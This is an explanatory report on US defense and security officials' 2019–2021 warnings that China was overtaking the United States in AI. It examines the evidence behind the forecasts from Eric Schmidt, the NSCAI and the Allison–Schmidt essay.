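# US Defense and Security Officials' Warnings, 2019–2021, That China Was Winning in AI

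## Who gave the warnings and what "winning in AI" meant

Between 2019 and 2021, several Americans who held defense posts or advised those who did warned that China was overtaking the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) or would soon do so. The best known was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to study the subject. Others ran the Defense Department or its AI office. Most thought the United States was still ahead but forecast that China could take the lead within about a decade if American policy did not change. The most extreme claim came from a former Air Force software chief, who said the contest was already over.

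### China's plan for 2030

Most of the warnings go back to one Chinese document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, within two weeks. By 2020, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications and become the "world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion).

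The same plan gives a fairly modest assessment of where China stood in 2017. The State Council claimed world leadership in voice and visual recognition, second place in the number of scientific papers and patents, and a special advantage in data and in demand for applications. But it conceded that China as a whole still trailed the developed countries, with no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips, and far too few top researchers. The plan is therefore good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted and how far behind they thought they were in 2017, but not of who was ahead in 2019 or 2021.

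Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The state then followed up. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to talk with officials, military researchers and executives. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) noted that President Xi Jinping had led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018 and that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan. Beijing did not publish a total, but Allen put it in the tens of billions of dollars. He also thought that most American commentary on China's AI efforts was far from the facts.

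### Washington's turn to great-power competition

US officials learned of the plan as American defense strategy was changing. Terrorism had dominated defense policy for most of the years since 2001, but the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2018 put competition with other powers first, above all China and Russia. A Chinese industrial plan that might have interested mainly trade officials a few years earlier now looked like a military matter.

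The reason was military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of turning civilian technology to military use and vice versa. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an older congressional body separate from the AI commission, took up AI and fusion in June 2019 at its *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). Robin Cleveland, its vice chairman, said that fusion ran through all of China's major industrial plans, including the one for AI, and that Xi had chaired the body overseeing it since 2017. Cleveland worried that American universities and companies could unknowingly help the Chinese military. On this view, every commercial advance by a Chinese technology company was also a potential military advance.

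### The bodies and the people

Congress created the AI commission in section 1051 of the annual defense authorization act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics, in its policy newsletter, named Representative Elise Stefanik of New York as the key lawmaker behind the provision. Congress chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one, HSToday reported. The members were technologists, academics, former officials and business executives, including some from companies that sold to the government.

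The commissioners' task was to find the "methods and means" of advancing American AI for national security and defense. Organizational papers that NSCAI (2020) released under a freedom-of-information request divide this task into ten headings, including workforce, foreign investment, ethics, the laws of war and data sharing. One heading covers how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI. Congress assumed an American lead and asked how to keep it, so the commission was bound to spend much of its time on threats to that lead. It could only make recommendations. The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019, according to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, and published as they went, including an interim report in November 2019. They approved the final report, of about 750 pages, on 1 March 2021, according to Axios's *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests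 more, commission warns* (2021).

Two other bodies come up often. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon office that coordinated military use of AI in these years. The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. Schmidt chaired both the board and the AI commission, but he told a House committee in January 2020 that he was speaking as a private citizen (*Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2020).

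Robert Work, the AI commission's vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense. Mark Esper was secretary of defense from July 2019 to November 2020. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was the JAIC's first director, serving until 2020, and Marine Corps Lieutenant General Michael Groen succeeded him. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in September 2021 and gave his much harsher verdict the next month.

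### What AI meant in 2019

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) defined AI as the ability of a computer system to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. It focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems trained for one kind of job, such as recognizing objects in images, transcribing speech, recommending films or spotting credit card fraud. It set aside artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across all intellectual tasks, because experts disagreed widely about when it might arrive. Its military example was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to detect and track objects in video so that analysts did not have to watch screens for hours.

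Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, were still a research subject. NSCAI cited the 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its final report of March 2021. It wrote that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose writing could nearly pass for a person's. The remark illustrates how hard AI is to forecast. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, after all the warnings, so "winning in AI" in 2019 meant something rather different from what the phrase suggests now.

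The commission needed some way to divide up so broad a field, and it took one from a member, Andrew Moore, then the head of AI at Google's cloud business. His "AI stack" has six elements:

- **Talent**: the people who create and manage everything else. The commission considered this the most important element.
- **Data**: the examples from which most systems learn, often with labels that people have added.
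- **Hardware**: the chips, storage and networks that supply computing power.
- **Algorithms**: the mathematical procedures that turn data into answers.
- **Applications**: the products that make those answers useful for a particular task.
- **Integration**: the engineering that fits all of this into existing equipment, data flows and ways of deciding.

An air force that wants software to find vehicles in drone video needs engineers, thousands of labelled frames, processors and a learning algorithm. It also needs a tool that flags the vehicles on a screen and works with the drones and command systems already in service. A country can be excellent at algorithms but very poor at this integration, which the commission said people had historically underestimated. Any single ranking of countries "in AI" therefore depends on an unstated decision about how much each element should count.

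### Three questions inside one word

The claim that China was winning in AI could mean that it was already ahead, that it was improving faster, or that it was adopting AI faster. Adoption is the use of existing AI in an economy, government or army, as distinct from the invention of better AI. A country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. In a 2019 comparison, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, scored the United States at 44.2 points out of 100 and China at 32.3, but found China "rapidly catching up" and ranked it first in adoption.

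Figures about growth are especially easy to misread as figures about position. NSCAI noted in its interim report that China's total spending on research and development rose thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015. The commission also projected that China would pass the United States in such spending within ten years, which means that it had not yet done so. The money was for research of every kind, and AI was a small part of it. To get from a growth rate to a date of overtaking, a forecaster has to assume that the rate will last, so most of the warnings were conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met, usually that "current trends" continue.

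People also confused leading in AI adoption with leading in AI overall. At a Pentagon briefing in April 2021, Work said that China was "a little bit ahead" in fielding applications at scale. Some minutes later, a television reporter told Groen that Work had described China as "way ahead". Work clarified that "we do not believe China is ahead right now in AI," according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Schmidt and Work had themselves mixed the two a month before. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications".

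The meaning of "winning" also depended on the area of competition. In research, the usual measures were scientific papers and citations. Schmidt granted in November 2019 that China led in some respects, but said that the "best and most original papers" still came from the West, as FedScoop reported in *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. In commerce, the measures were companies, investment and products. The interim report has evidence for both sides, with Chinese firms doing well in e-commerce, health care and education, and more than 2,000 AI startups in the United States, twice as many as in any other country.

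The military contest was the hardest to judge because armies had fielded so little AI. The commission wrote in 2019 that most national security uses of AI were still "theory and possibility". It complained that the United States had broad strengths in AI but was failing to turn them into military advantages. During the Cold War, government laboratories had produced technology that then spread to business, but companies had AI first, and the Pentagon had to adapt their products under outdated purchasing rules. Chinese strategists saw an opportunity in this, and Allen reports that they hoped for a military "leapfrog". They expected the United States to be slow to switch to AI weapons because it had carriers and stealth aircraft to maintain and powerful interests defending them, while China had less to protect.

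Many of the warnings depend on treating strength in one area as evidence of strength in another. If military-civil fusion worked as Beijing intended, a Chinese lead in commercial face recognition, for example, would soon become a military asset, whereas an American lead in research might stay in the laboratory. If fusion worked badly, the inference fails. The existence of the policy does not show how well fusion worked, and neither do counts of papers and startups.

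### The warnings in order of strength

The table below runs from the most qualified warning to the most absolute. Work appears twice because his warning to a joint House hearing in March 2021 about what would happen if the Pentagon did not reform (USNI News' *Panel* (2021)) was stronger than what he told reporters in April. The essay by Schmidt and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, exists in more than one version, including The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* Esper has no row because, in the line Work quoted, he said the winner in AI would hold a battlefield advantage for decades but not which country was closer to winning.

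The warnings did not simply grow stronger over time. As late as July 2021, the Pentagon's public aim was to keep a lead it believed it had. Seldin (2021), in *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence*, described the new Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, as set on maintaining American dominance. Only Chaillan, whom the *Financial Times* interviewed after he resigned, said that China had already won.

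| Date | Who | Who was ahead at the time | What would follow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Groen | Hard to measure; each side had strengths | China intended to dominate by 2030 | Rev |
| November 2019 | AI commission, interim report | United States | It *could* lose its place in the coming decade without a reversal of trends | NSCAI |
| April 2021 | Work, to reporters | United States overall; China in three of six elements | A *risk* of falling behind unless fully in the competition by 2025 | Rev |
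| March 2021 | AI commission, final report | China a peer in many areas, leader in some applications | China *able* to pass the United States within a decade if trends do not change | Axios; Schmidt and Work |
| March 2021 | Work, to Congress | United States | China *will* overtake within a decade if the Pentagon does not act | USNI News |
| January 2020 | Schmidt | United States, with a fragile lead | China overtakes in five to ten years on current trends | Schmidt |
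| 2019–2020 | Allison and Schmidt | China already a full peer | China on course to overtake within a decade | The National Interest |
| October 2021 | Chaillan | China | Nothing; the contest was "already over" | *Financial Times* |

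## Eric Schmidt's forecast that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years

Schmidt's best-known dates come from a conference on AI and security that the Center for a New American Security held on 1 November 2017. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and already chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Two defense news articles, Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) and Military.com's *Google Exec* (2017), reported that he expected China to move ahead by 2025. *Google Exec* added that this would happen if America did not change its mindset.

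### Whose dates they were

The transcript of *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (Schmidt, 2017) is less clear-cut. Asked how the two countries compared, Schmidt replied that he had read China's new AI strategy and found it simple. He said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Then he told the audience to stop for a second, because the Chinese government had said that. He was bluntly paraphrasing Beijing's targets, and his version of the 2025 target was much stronger than the original, in which the State Council promised to lead in *some* technologies.

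Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when someone in the audience asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would last through that period while China caught up extremely quickly, so that the two would "possibly" be at the same level by the end of it, in late 2022. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then, and he gave no date for China to do so.

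People began misstating the dates before the session was over. A State Department official told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020. Neither Schmidt nor the State Council had said this, but Schmidt did not correct the date. A month later, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the same think tank, the Center for a New American Security, gave the Chinese plan's target date for world leadership in AI as 2025 instead of 2030.

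Schmidt's evidence in 2017 was mostly anecdotal. When Google took AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, to the Chinese city of Wuzhen earlier that year, he was struck that all of China's top computer scientists had come to watch. He also mentioned that Chinese programmers often won international coding contests. These are reasonable grounds for taking Chinese engineers seriously, which was his point, but not for estimating when China would overtake the United States.

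### The testimony of January 2020

Schmidt's central argument to the House science committee on 29 January 2020 was that without serious, immediate investment, the United States stood to lose its lead in critical technologies by the end of the decade. He said that by most estimates the United States was the global leader in AI, but he called that lead fragile and cited a study projecting that China would overtake the United States in "only five to ten years" on current trends. He thought that was about right, based on his own experience, including frequent contact with Chinese technologists.

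Schmidt's new range of 2025 to 2030 for a Chinese lead fits quite well with his 2017 forecast that China might reach parity in 2022. It looks like a delay only in comparison with the 2017 headlines, which gave his date as 2025.

Schmidt also used the forecast to urge Congress to act. He made six proposals, the first of which was more funding. Federal spending on research and development had peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 and fallen to 0.61 percent by 2017, below its 1953 level, and he wanted AI funding raised to several times its level at the time. He closed by saying that such steps could extend American leadership beyond what many experts predicted. The forecast would be wrong if the trends he cited had never pointed to China overtaking the United States, but not merely because Congress acted, as he hoped, and China stayed behind.

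### The Global AI Index

The study was the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media, a British news company, released on 3 December 2019. It ranked 54 countries on 150 indicators under seven headings: talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial ventures. The United States came first with almost twice China's score.

In *On The Global AI Index* (Zicari, 2020), Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who ran the index, explained how it was built. It measures "capacity", a country's ability to produce and sustain AI, now and in the future. Talent, research and investment carry the most weight. Tortoise consulted experts to set the weights. Mousavizadeh conceded that the weights were subjective, but the company's tests suggested that they mattered much less than the underlying values. About 4.5 percent of the data was missing, and Tortoise filled the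 gaps with zeros, averages, older figures or estimates from a model.

Much of the data on people came from the American websites GitHub, LinkedIn, Kaggle and Stack Overflow, so the index may well have undercounted Chinese engineers. It also had little information on chips and data, and Mousavizadeh hoped to add figures on chip design, trade in computing hardware and the size of national datasets. Those omissions probably had opposite effects on China's score, since the State Council had itself named chips as a Chinese weakness and data as a strength. The index also could not include secret defense budgets. Still, as a rough measure of who was ahead in civilian AI in 2019, the index is the most relevant part of Schmidt's testimony, and it put the United States ahead by a wide margin.

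Tortoise's launch article, as reposted by Low (2019) in *Latest AI Index Reports US Still Leading But China Will Surpass It*, has one sentence on China overtaking the United States. It states that, on current growth, "experts predict" this will happen in five to ten years. Mousavizadeh used the same words in Zicari's interview. Tortoise did not name the experts, define "current growth" or give a calculation in either place. The index was also new and had only one set of scores, which is not enough to calculate how fast a score is growing. A country with half the leader's score would need its score to grow roughly 7 to 15 percent a year faster than the leader's to draw level in five to ten years, and Tortoise gave no evidence that China's would.

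It did publish growth figures for some individual indicators, and one pair shows how much an extrapolation of "current growth" depends on the method. On GitHub, where programmers share code, Chinese contributions to AI projects rose from 150 a year in 2015 to 13,000 in 2019, while American contributions rose from 7,000 to 42,000. China's count was roughly tripling every year, and America's was growing by a bit more than half. If both growth rates continue, China passes the United States in under two years. If each country's annual contributions instead keep rising by their average yearly increase, about 3,200 for China and 8,750 for the United States, China never catches up and the gap keeps widening.

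The claim got firmer as people repeated it. Tortoise had attributed it to unnamed experts, but the South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* attributed it to the report itself. Low's headline on the repost cut the range to "5 Years", and Schmidt told Congress that the study had "projected" it. Schmidt's endorsement adds some weight because he knew the industry and had visited China often, but it is one informed person's judgment, and the index does not independently support it.

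In *On the New Tortoise Global AI Index* (2021), Zicari interviewed Mousavizadeh again, this time about the next edition, which had 143 indicators. She called China's rapid improvement the most striking result and attributed it mostly to research, but said the United States was "still streets ahead".

### The Allen Institute's count of cited papers

Schmidt also told the committee that Chinese researchers would probably overtake Americans by 2025 in the most-cited one percent of AI papers. The method behind this forecast can be examined. In March 2019 Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, analyzed more than two million papers for the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle.

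They took every journal and conference paper up to the end of 2018 that Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly work, classified as artificial intelligence. Then they used a rule of thumb to assign papers to countries. They counted a paper as American if any author's institution had a website ending in .com or .edu. They counted it as Chinese if it was written in Simplified Chinese, or if any author's institution had a website ending in .cn or .hk or a name containing "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven place and university names. About 5.5 percent of each country's papers counted for both. For each year, they ranked the papers by estimated citations and calculated each country's share of the top half, the top tenth and the top hundredth. They then fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's share and extended the lines until they crossed.

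| Papers counted | When China passes the United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 2006 | Actual count |
| Most-cited 50% | 2019 | Projection, one year past the data |
| Most-cited 10% | Early 2020 | Projection, just over a year past the data |
| Most-cited 1% | 2025 | Projection, about seven years past the data |

The projection for the top tenth is fairly convincing. The American share fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, when the Chinese share was 26.5 percent and rising steeply, so a slight trend would be enough to close the gap of 2.5 points. The projection for the top hundredth, which Schmidt used, is much shakier. Cady and Etzioni extended a five-year trend by about seven years and gave no margin of error. The tier had only about 1,400 papers in 2018, so a modest number of papers can change the slope. Their copy of the database also dated from 21 February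 2019, when papers from 2018 had been out for between two and fourteen months. The most recent citation counts were therefore the least settled, and the points at the ends of a straight-line fit have the most influence on its slope.

Cady and Etzioni acknowledged several weaknesses in their analysis. It counted Alibaba as American because of its .com address, although fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation. Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions, possibly because of a fault in the data. They also planned to check whether authors tend to cite people of their own nationality. If so, China's citation share would rise partly because there were more Chinese authors. But citations lag behind influence, they noted, so the figures might understate China's recent progress. They did not mention that their rule also leaves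 out American institutions with .gov or .org addresses, such as the national laboratories and their own Allen Institute.

They also noted that the United States was still firmly ahead in best-paper awards, which committees of experts choose, but Schmidt left that out. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese AI, thought the time horizon was "farther out", according to TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019). The institute's follow-up appeared in May 2021, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, lists it under the title "China is closing in on the US in AI research". The title suggests that China had not yet passed the United States across the board, though a title alone can't show what had happened in each tier.

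Of Schmidt's indicators of the future, this one comes closest to measuring AI itself, but it measures published research, which anyone can read. A country whose scientists write the most-cited papers gains skilled people and some head start, but not exclusive use of the results, because an American company can build on a paper from Beijing the week it appears.

### Supercomputers, 5G, research spending and GDP

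The remaining figures have less to do with AI. Schmidt said, without giving a source, that China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States. Processing power matters for AI, but a count of machines gives the fastest computer in the world the same weight as the slowest one on the list, so a country can have twice as many machines and less total power. The count also misses most of the relevant hardware. Many supercomputers are used for weather, physics or engineering, while a technology company may train its AI models in a data center that no supercomputer list includes. A figure relevant to the forecast would measure the total processing power available for AI and show who could use it.

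China also had about 15 times as many base stations connecting phones to 5G networks as the United States did. China has more than four times as many people, so it had about three and a half times as many stations per person. Fast networks help companies deliver AI products to phones and collect data from them, so this lead matters for AI adoption but does very little for the people designing the models.

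Schmidt also cited forecasts that China would spend more than the United States on research and development of all kinds by 2030, and that its economy would probably become the larger one some time after that. Wealth and research budgets do eventually contribute to AI, but an economy that became the larger one only after 2030 could not explain China overtaking in AI between 2025 and 2030. The two forecasts support a different claim Schmidt made, that in the 2030s the United States would face a rival with a bigger economy and a bigger research budget. Although that claim is not a forecast about AI, it seems a sensible thing to tell a committee that sets science policy.

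In his recommendations, Schmidt cited a survey in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25 percent of Americans. The survey is arguably better evidence about adoption than the base stations are.

### Why Schmidt objected to "arms race"

Schmidt, who is often quoted in stories about an AI arms race, consistently disliked the phrase. When the State Department official raised it in 2017, Schmidt answered that China's progress concerned him but did not necessarily mean an arms race, and that it depended on how things were done. Defense One reported that one of his reasons was that treating AI as a weapon was limiting at best.

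In January 2020 Schmidt told the House committee that speaking of an arms race was "too simplistic", because the competition was not zero-sum. Researchers in each country benefited from breakthroughs in the other, since so much of the work was public or joint. The number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had doubled in a decade. He wanted the two countries to cooperate on climate, disaster relief and health care, and to discuss AI safety, meaning how to ensure that systems do only what their designers intend. He thought that simply severing technological ties would do the United States significant harm. But he also worried about Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft, and about the spread of Chinese surveillance technology to other governments.

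The qualification was repeated less widely than the forecast. The Tortoise article that was the source of his five-to-ten-year estimate opens by describing a world in an "unprecedented AI arms race". When Schmidt wrote in the *New York Times* a month after the hearing, The Next Web's *Eric Schmidt says big tech needs government help to keep up* (2020) summarized his aim as keeping America's lead in "the AI arms race".

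### From the *New York Times* to the Senate

*I Used to Run Google. Silicon Valley Could Lose to China* (Schmidt, 2020), published on 27 February 2020, was mainly about the role of government. Schmidt recalled that federal grants had given many of Silicon Valley's leaders their start, himself included. He argued that Americans had since put "too much faith in the private sector", as The Next Web quoted him, and that Washington needed to get involved again. He had spoken in the House as a private citizen, but the newspaper identified him as chairman of both the AI commission and the Defense Innovation Board, so its readers had more reason to take his view as semi-official.

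Later that year, Schmidt gave a vaguer timeline. He said at an online event in August that if the United States failed to act, people would ask "in 10 or 20 years" how they had missed this (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). In September he told the BBC that the United States was ahead in technology for now but that the gap was closing fast, and that China had caught up in publishing papers (Vaswani, 2020, *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt*). He presumably meant the better papers, since by Cady and Etzioni's count China had passed the United States in the number of AI papers 14 years earlier.

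On 23 February 2021, a week before the AI commission published its final report, Schmidt testified to the Senate Committee on Armed Services, again in a personal capacity. His written statement, included in the hearing record *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (Senate Committee on Armed Services, 2022), said that China "could" surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower within the next decade. In January 2020 he had endorsed a forecast that it *would* do so in five to ten years. The 2021 wording was less certain and gave no earliest date, but his tone had hardened, and he now called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies a national crisis.

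The other statement came in reply to Senator Joni Ernst, who had asked how the Pentagon's AI efforts compared with China's. Schmidt said that the United States was only one or two years ahead, "not five or ten". This was an estimate of the lead, whereas his 2020 forecast of five to ten years was an estimate of how long China would take to close it. A short lead does not by itself mean that it will soon disappear. To close a gap of one or two years in five to ten, China would have to progress between 10 and 40 percent faster than the United States for that whole period, which is possible, so the two estimates are consistent.

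Schmidt did not explain his estimate of one or two years. He had just told Ernst that it was hard to know what China was doing internally, and had referred the senators to a classified report. The estimate also did not apply to the whole field. Later in the hearing, he said that Chinese face recognition was generations ahead of what was possible in the West because of the state's surveillance of its citizens, and that China was far ahead in electronic commerce and mobile payments.

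Schmidt expected any American lead to be short because, he told the Senate committee, China would immediately adopt whatever researchers released openly. He said this made the threat "very, very real". A year earlier, he had also told the House that research crosses borders freely, but as a reason not to think of the competition as zero-sum.

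## The Allison and Schmidt essay that called China a full peer

A month before Schmidt told the House committee that the American lead was fragile, Graham Allison published an essay that said China was already an equal. Allison, a former director of Harvard's Belfer Center, had written a book on the danger of war between the two countries. The essay appeared in The National Interest on 22 December 2019, and in the magazine's January 2020 print issue under the title *The Clash of AI Superpowers* (Allison, 2020). Allison was the only named author, but he said he had spent a year working with "a prominent leader in the technology industry". In the closing note in The National Interest, he thanked this person, who had asked to remain anonymous.

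In August 2020, the Belfer Center published nearly the same text under the title *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, with 58 footnotes and Schmidt as co-author. The sentence about a year's collaboration now referred to the two of them, so the anonymous leader in the first version was almost certainly Schmidt. Readers of that version had no way to know this. In it, Allison had apparently quoted his own collaborator, identified only as "former Google CEO Eric Schmidt," and offered advice to the AI commission that Schmidt chaired.

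*The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) later called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and credited the phrase to Schmidt, though Allison had first published it under his own name alone. Schmidt had also reviewed that paper before publication, so the three texts repeat a single judgment.

### What "peer" meant

The National Interest essay called China a peer "in commercial and national security applications of AI", which is mainly a claim about adoption. Allison rejected the view that China could never be more than a "near-peer". Yet in the same essay he forecast that the United States would keep "a narrow lead over the next five years" before China caught up and quickly passed it. A country that is narrowly behind and gaining is more or less a "near-peer". Perhaps he meant that China had drawn level in applications but not in AI as a whole, but he didn't say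 so. The 2020 version also kept the five-year forecast, which moved the end of the American lead from late 2024 to mid-2025.

Allison gave very little evidence for the national security half of the claim. He used German submarines in 1914, American football and the recent drone attack on Saudi oil facilities to illustrate what AI might do in a war. He gave no example of an AI system that the Chinese military had, and he thought the armed forces of both countries were "playing catch-up" with private companies. His closest example was the Chinese state's use of face recognition at home. Nearly all his evidence for parity was civilian, arranged under six headings: product markets, financial markets, papers and patents, international competitions, talent, and national "operating environments".

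### Payments, drones and 5G

Allison and Schmidt began with consumers, writing that WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment app, had 900 million users while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. They added that the Chinese spent $50 through their phones for every dollar Americans did. The first comparison is doubtful. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, put users of mobile payments of every kind at 525 million in China and 55 million in the United States, a ratio of about ten to one instead of forty to one. Their total for all of China is well below the essay's figure for WeChat Pay alone.

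More importantly, a phone payment needs hardly any AI. The software identifies the buyer and the seller and moves money between their accounts. AI helps catch fraud and assess credit risk, but banks use it for credit cards as well. Americans already had cards that worked, which probably explains most of the difference. Allison and Schmidt included payments because they generate detailed records of consumer behavior that AI systems can learn from. But that makes payments evidence about data, and their value as evidence depends on the overall argument about data.

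The drone and 5G figures have the same problem. DJI, a Shenzhen company, had 70 percent of the world market for commercial drones. Allison and Schmidt wrote that without "elementary AI" these drones would be hobby helicopters. The AI was elementary, and DJI could have won that share with better motors, cameras and prices. Huawei's 28 percent of the telecom equipment market reflects radio engineering and manufacturing. Like Schmidt's count of base stations, it is at most evidence of AI adoption.

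Face recognition is much better evidence, because a company can't lead in it without good AI. In a 2018 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Chinese teams took the top five places. But Allison and Schmidt also wrote that the United States had "essentially conceded the race" over privacy. The result is therefore good evidence of Chinese skill, but weaker evidence of what American engineers could have done. Allison and colleagues added in 2021 that the United States was still a strong contender in computer vision, the wider field that includes face recognition.

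On speech recognition, Allison and Schmidt compared the 700 million users of iFlytek, a Chinese company, with 375 million for Apple's Siri, citing an iFlytek press release. They also wrote that iFlytek regularly beat Google, Microsoft and others in contests, citing a blog post by the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

### Investment and patents

On financial markets, Allison and Schmidt reported that of every ten dollars of venture capital invested in AI in 2018, five went to Chinese startups and four to American ones. Their source was a magazine article from February 2018, so its figures could only have been for 2017. Castro and colleagues found that Chinese startups did raise more than American ones in 2017, but not in 2016 or 2018. Over 2017 and 2018 together, American startups raised $16.9 billion and Chinese startups $13.5 billion. Those totals are close enough to support the word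 "peer", at least in fundraising, but they show American startups ahead, contrary to the essay.

Investment reflects what investors expect to earn, and their expectations change. In 2019, Allison counted five American and five Chinese companies among the ten most valuable AI startups. In 2021, he and his colleagues counted seven American and three Chinese companies.

According to the essay, China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018 and had six times as many patent publications in deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. Filings are a poor measure of invention because, as the Washington think tank CEPA has pointed out, Chinese filers are rewarded for the number of patents they submit and not for what the patents earn. Among patents that other inventors cite often, Castro and colleagues found 28,031 groups of related American patents and 691 Chinese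 ones. That count goes back to 1960, so it includes decades in which China filed almost nothing, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. A fairer measure may be applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which inventors use to seek protection in several countries. The United States had 1,863 and China 1,085.

Allison and Schmidt anticipated this objection. They told readers to take raw patent numbers "with a grain of salt, since not all patents are equal". When they cited the Allen Institute projection that Schmidt later used in Congress, they conceded that China was still behind in breakthrough papers. But both caveats are in parentheses, and neither changed their conclusion that China was laying the groundwork for "a generational advantage in AI".

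### Go, reading tests and school olympiads

In The National Interest, Allison named the wrong loser of two Go matches. He wrote that AlphaGo Master, a version of DeepMind's Go program, defeated Lee Sedol in 2017, and that Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Lee eight months later. Lee had lost to an earlier AlphaGo in 2016, as Allison wrote elsewhere in the essay. The Chinese world number one, Ke Jie, lost to AlphaGo in May 2017, according to Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017), and to Fine Art on 17 January 2018, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. The dates in the essay fit Ke's losses, so Allison evidently mixed up the names. The mistake does not affect his argument, but it remained after 58 footnotes were added, and Allison and his later co-authors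 corrected it only in 2021.

Allison stressed that Fine Art gave its opponent, Ke Jie, a head start of two stones, which DeepMind had been "unwilling to offer". The International Go Federation quotes Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's creators, as writing that AlphaGo Master had beaten him after giving him four. Huang was a weaker player than Ke Jie, so the two games are not equivalent, but DeepMind's failure to offer a champion the same terms in public is weak evidence that its program was worse. Fine Art's win still showed that a Chinese company could reach the top level in Go within months of DeepMind, which is real evidence of AI ability but not necessarily of parity. Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) carried the argument that a country which doesn't start over when the leading researchers do is "following, not leading".

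Allison also cited SQuAD, a public contest run by Stanford in which a program reads a passage and answers questions about it, or recognizes that the passage contains no answer. He wrote that Chinese teams held three of the top five places, including first. The dates and scores on the leaderboard confirm this. When the essay appeared, the insurer Ping An was first and fourth, and the startup CloudWalk was third. But the Chinese teams were very good at improving models that Google had published. All three entries built on ALBERT or XLNet, language models that Google researchers had developed with American universities and institutes. Synced's *iFLYTEK & HIT Reading Comprehension Model Betters Humans, Tops SQuAD2.0 Leaderboard* (2019) describes iFlytek's winning entry that spring, which also extended a Google model, BERT.

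Chinese teams could also do well without BERT. In January 2018, nine months before BERT first appeared on the leaderboard, Alibaba's own model scored 82.44 on an easier version of the test, just above the human score of 82.304, according to Alibaba Cloud.

The remaining contests were for students. Chinese teams took the top three places in an aerial robotics competition for universities, and Chinese teenagers had won 84 gold medals to the Americans' 52 at the International Olympiad in Informatics. A country that trains many excellent young programmers will probably have a larger number of excellent AI researchers in ten years, if those programmers choose that field and stay.

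### Graduates

Under talent, Allison and Schmidt counted 185,000 computer science graduates a year in China and 65,000 in the United States. These totals cover the whole discipline, in which most graduates never work on AI, and they don't measure how much each graduate knows. *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States*, a 2019 study led by Prashant Loyalka of Stanford, gave the same examination to final-year students in all four countries, including 6,847 Americans and 678 Chinese. The Americans scored between 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations higher than students in the other three countries, which put the average American about level with students at those countries' elite universities. According to Perry's *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills*, China's elite programs also produced about half as many graduates as America's.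 The examination tested general computer science rather than AI, but its results make the three-to-one ratio much weaker evidence of a Chinese advantage in talent.

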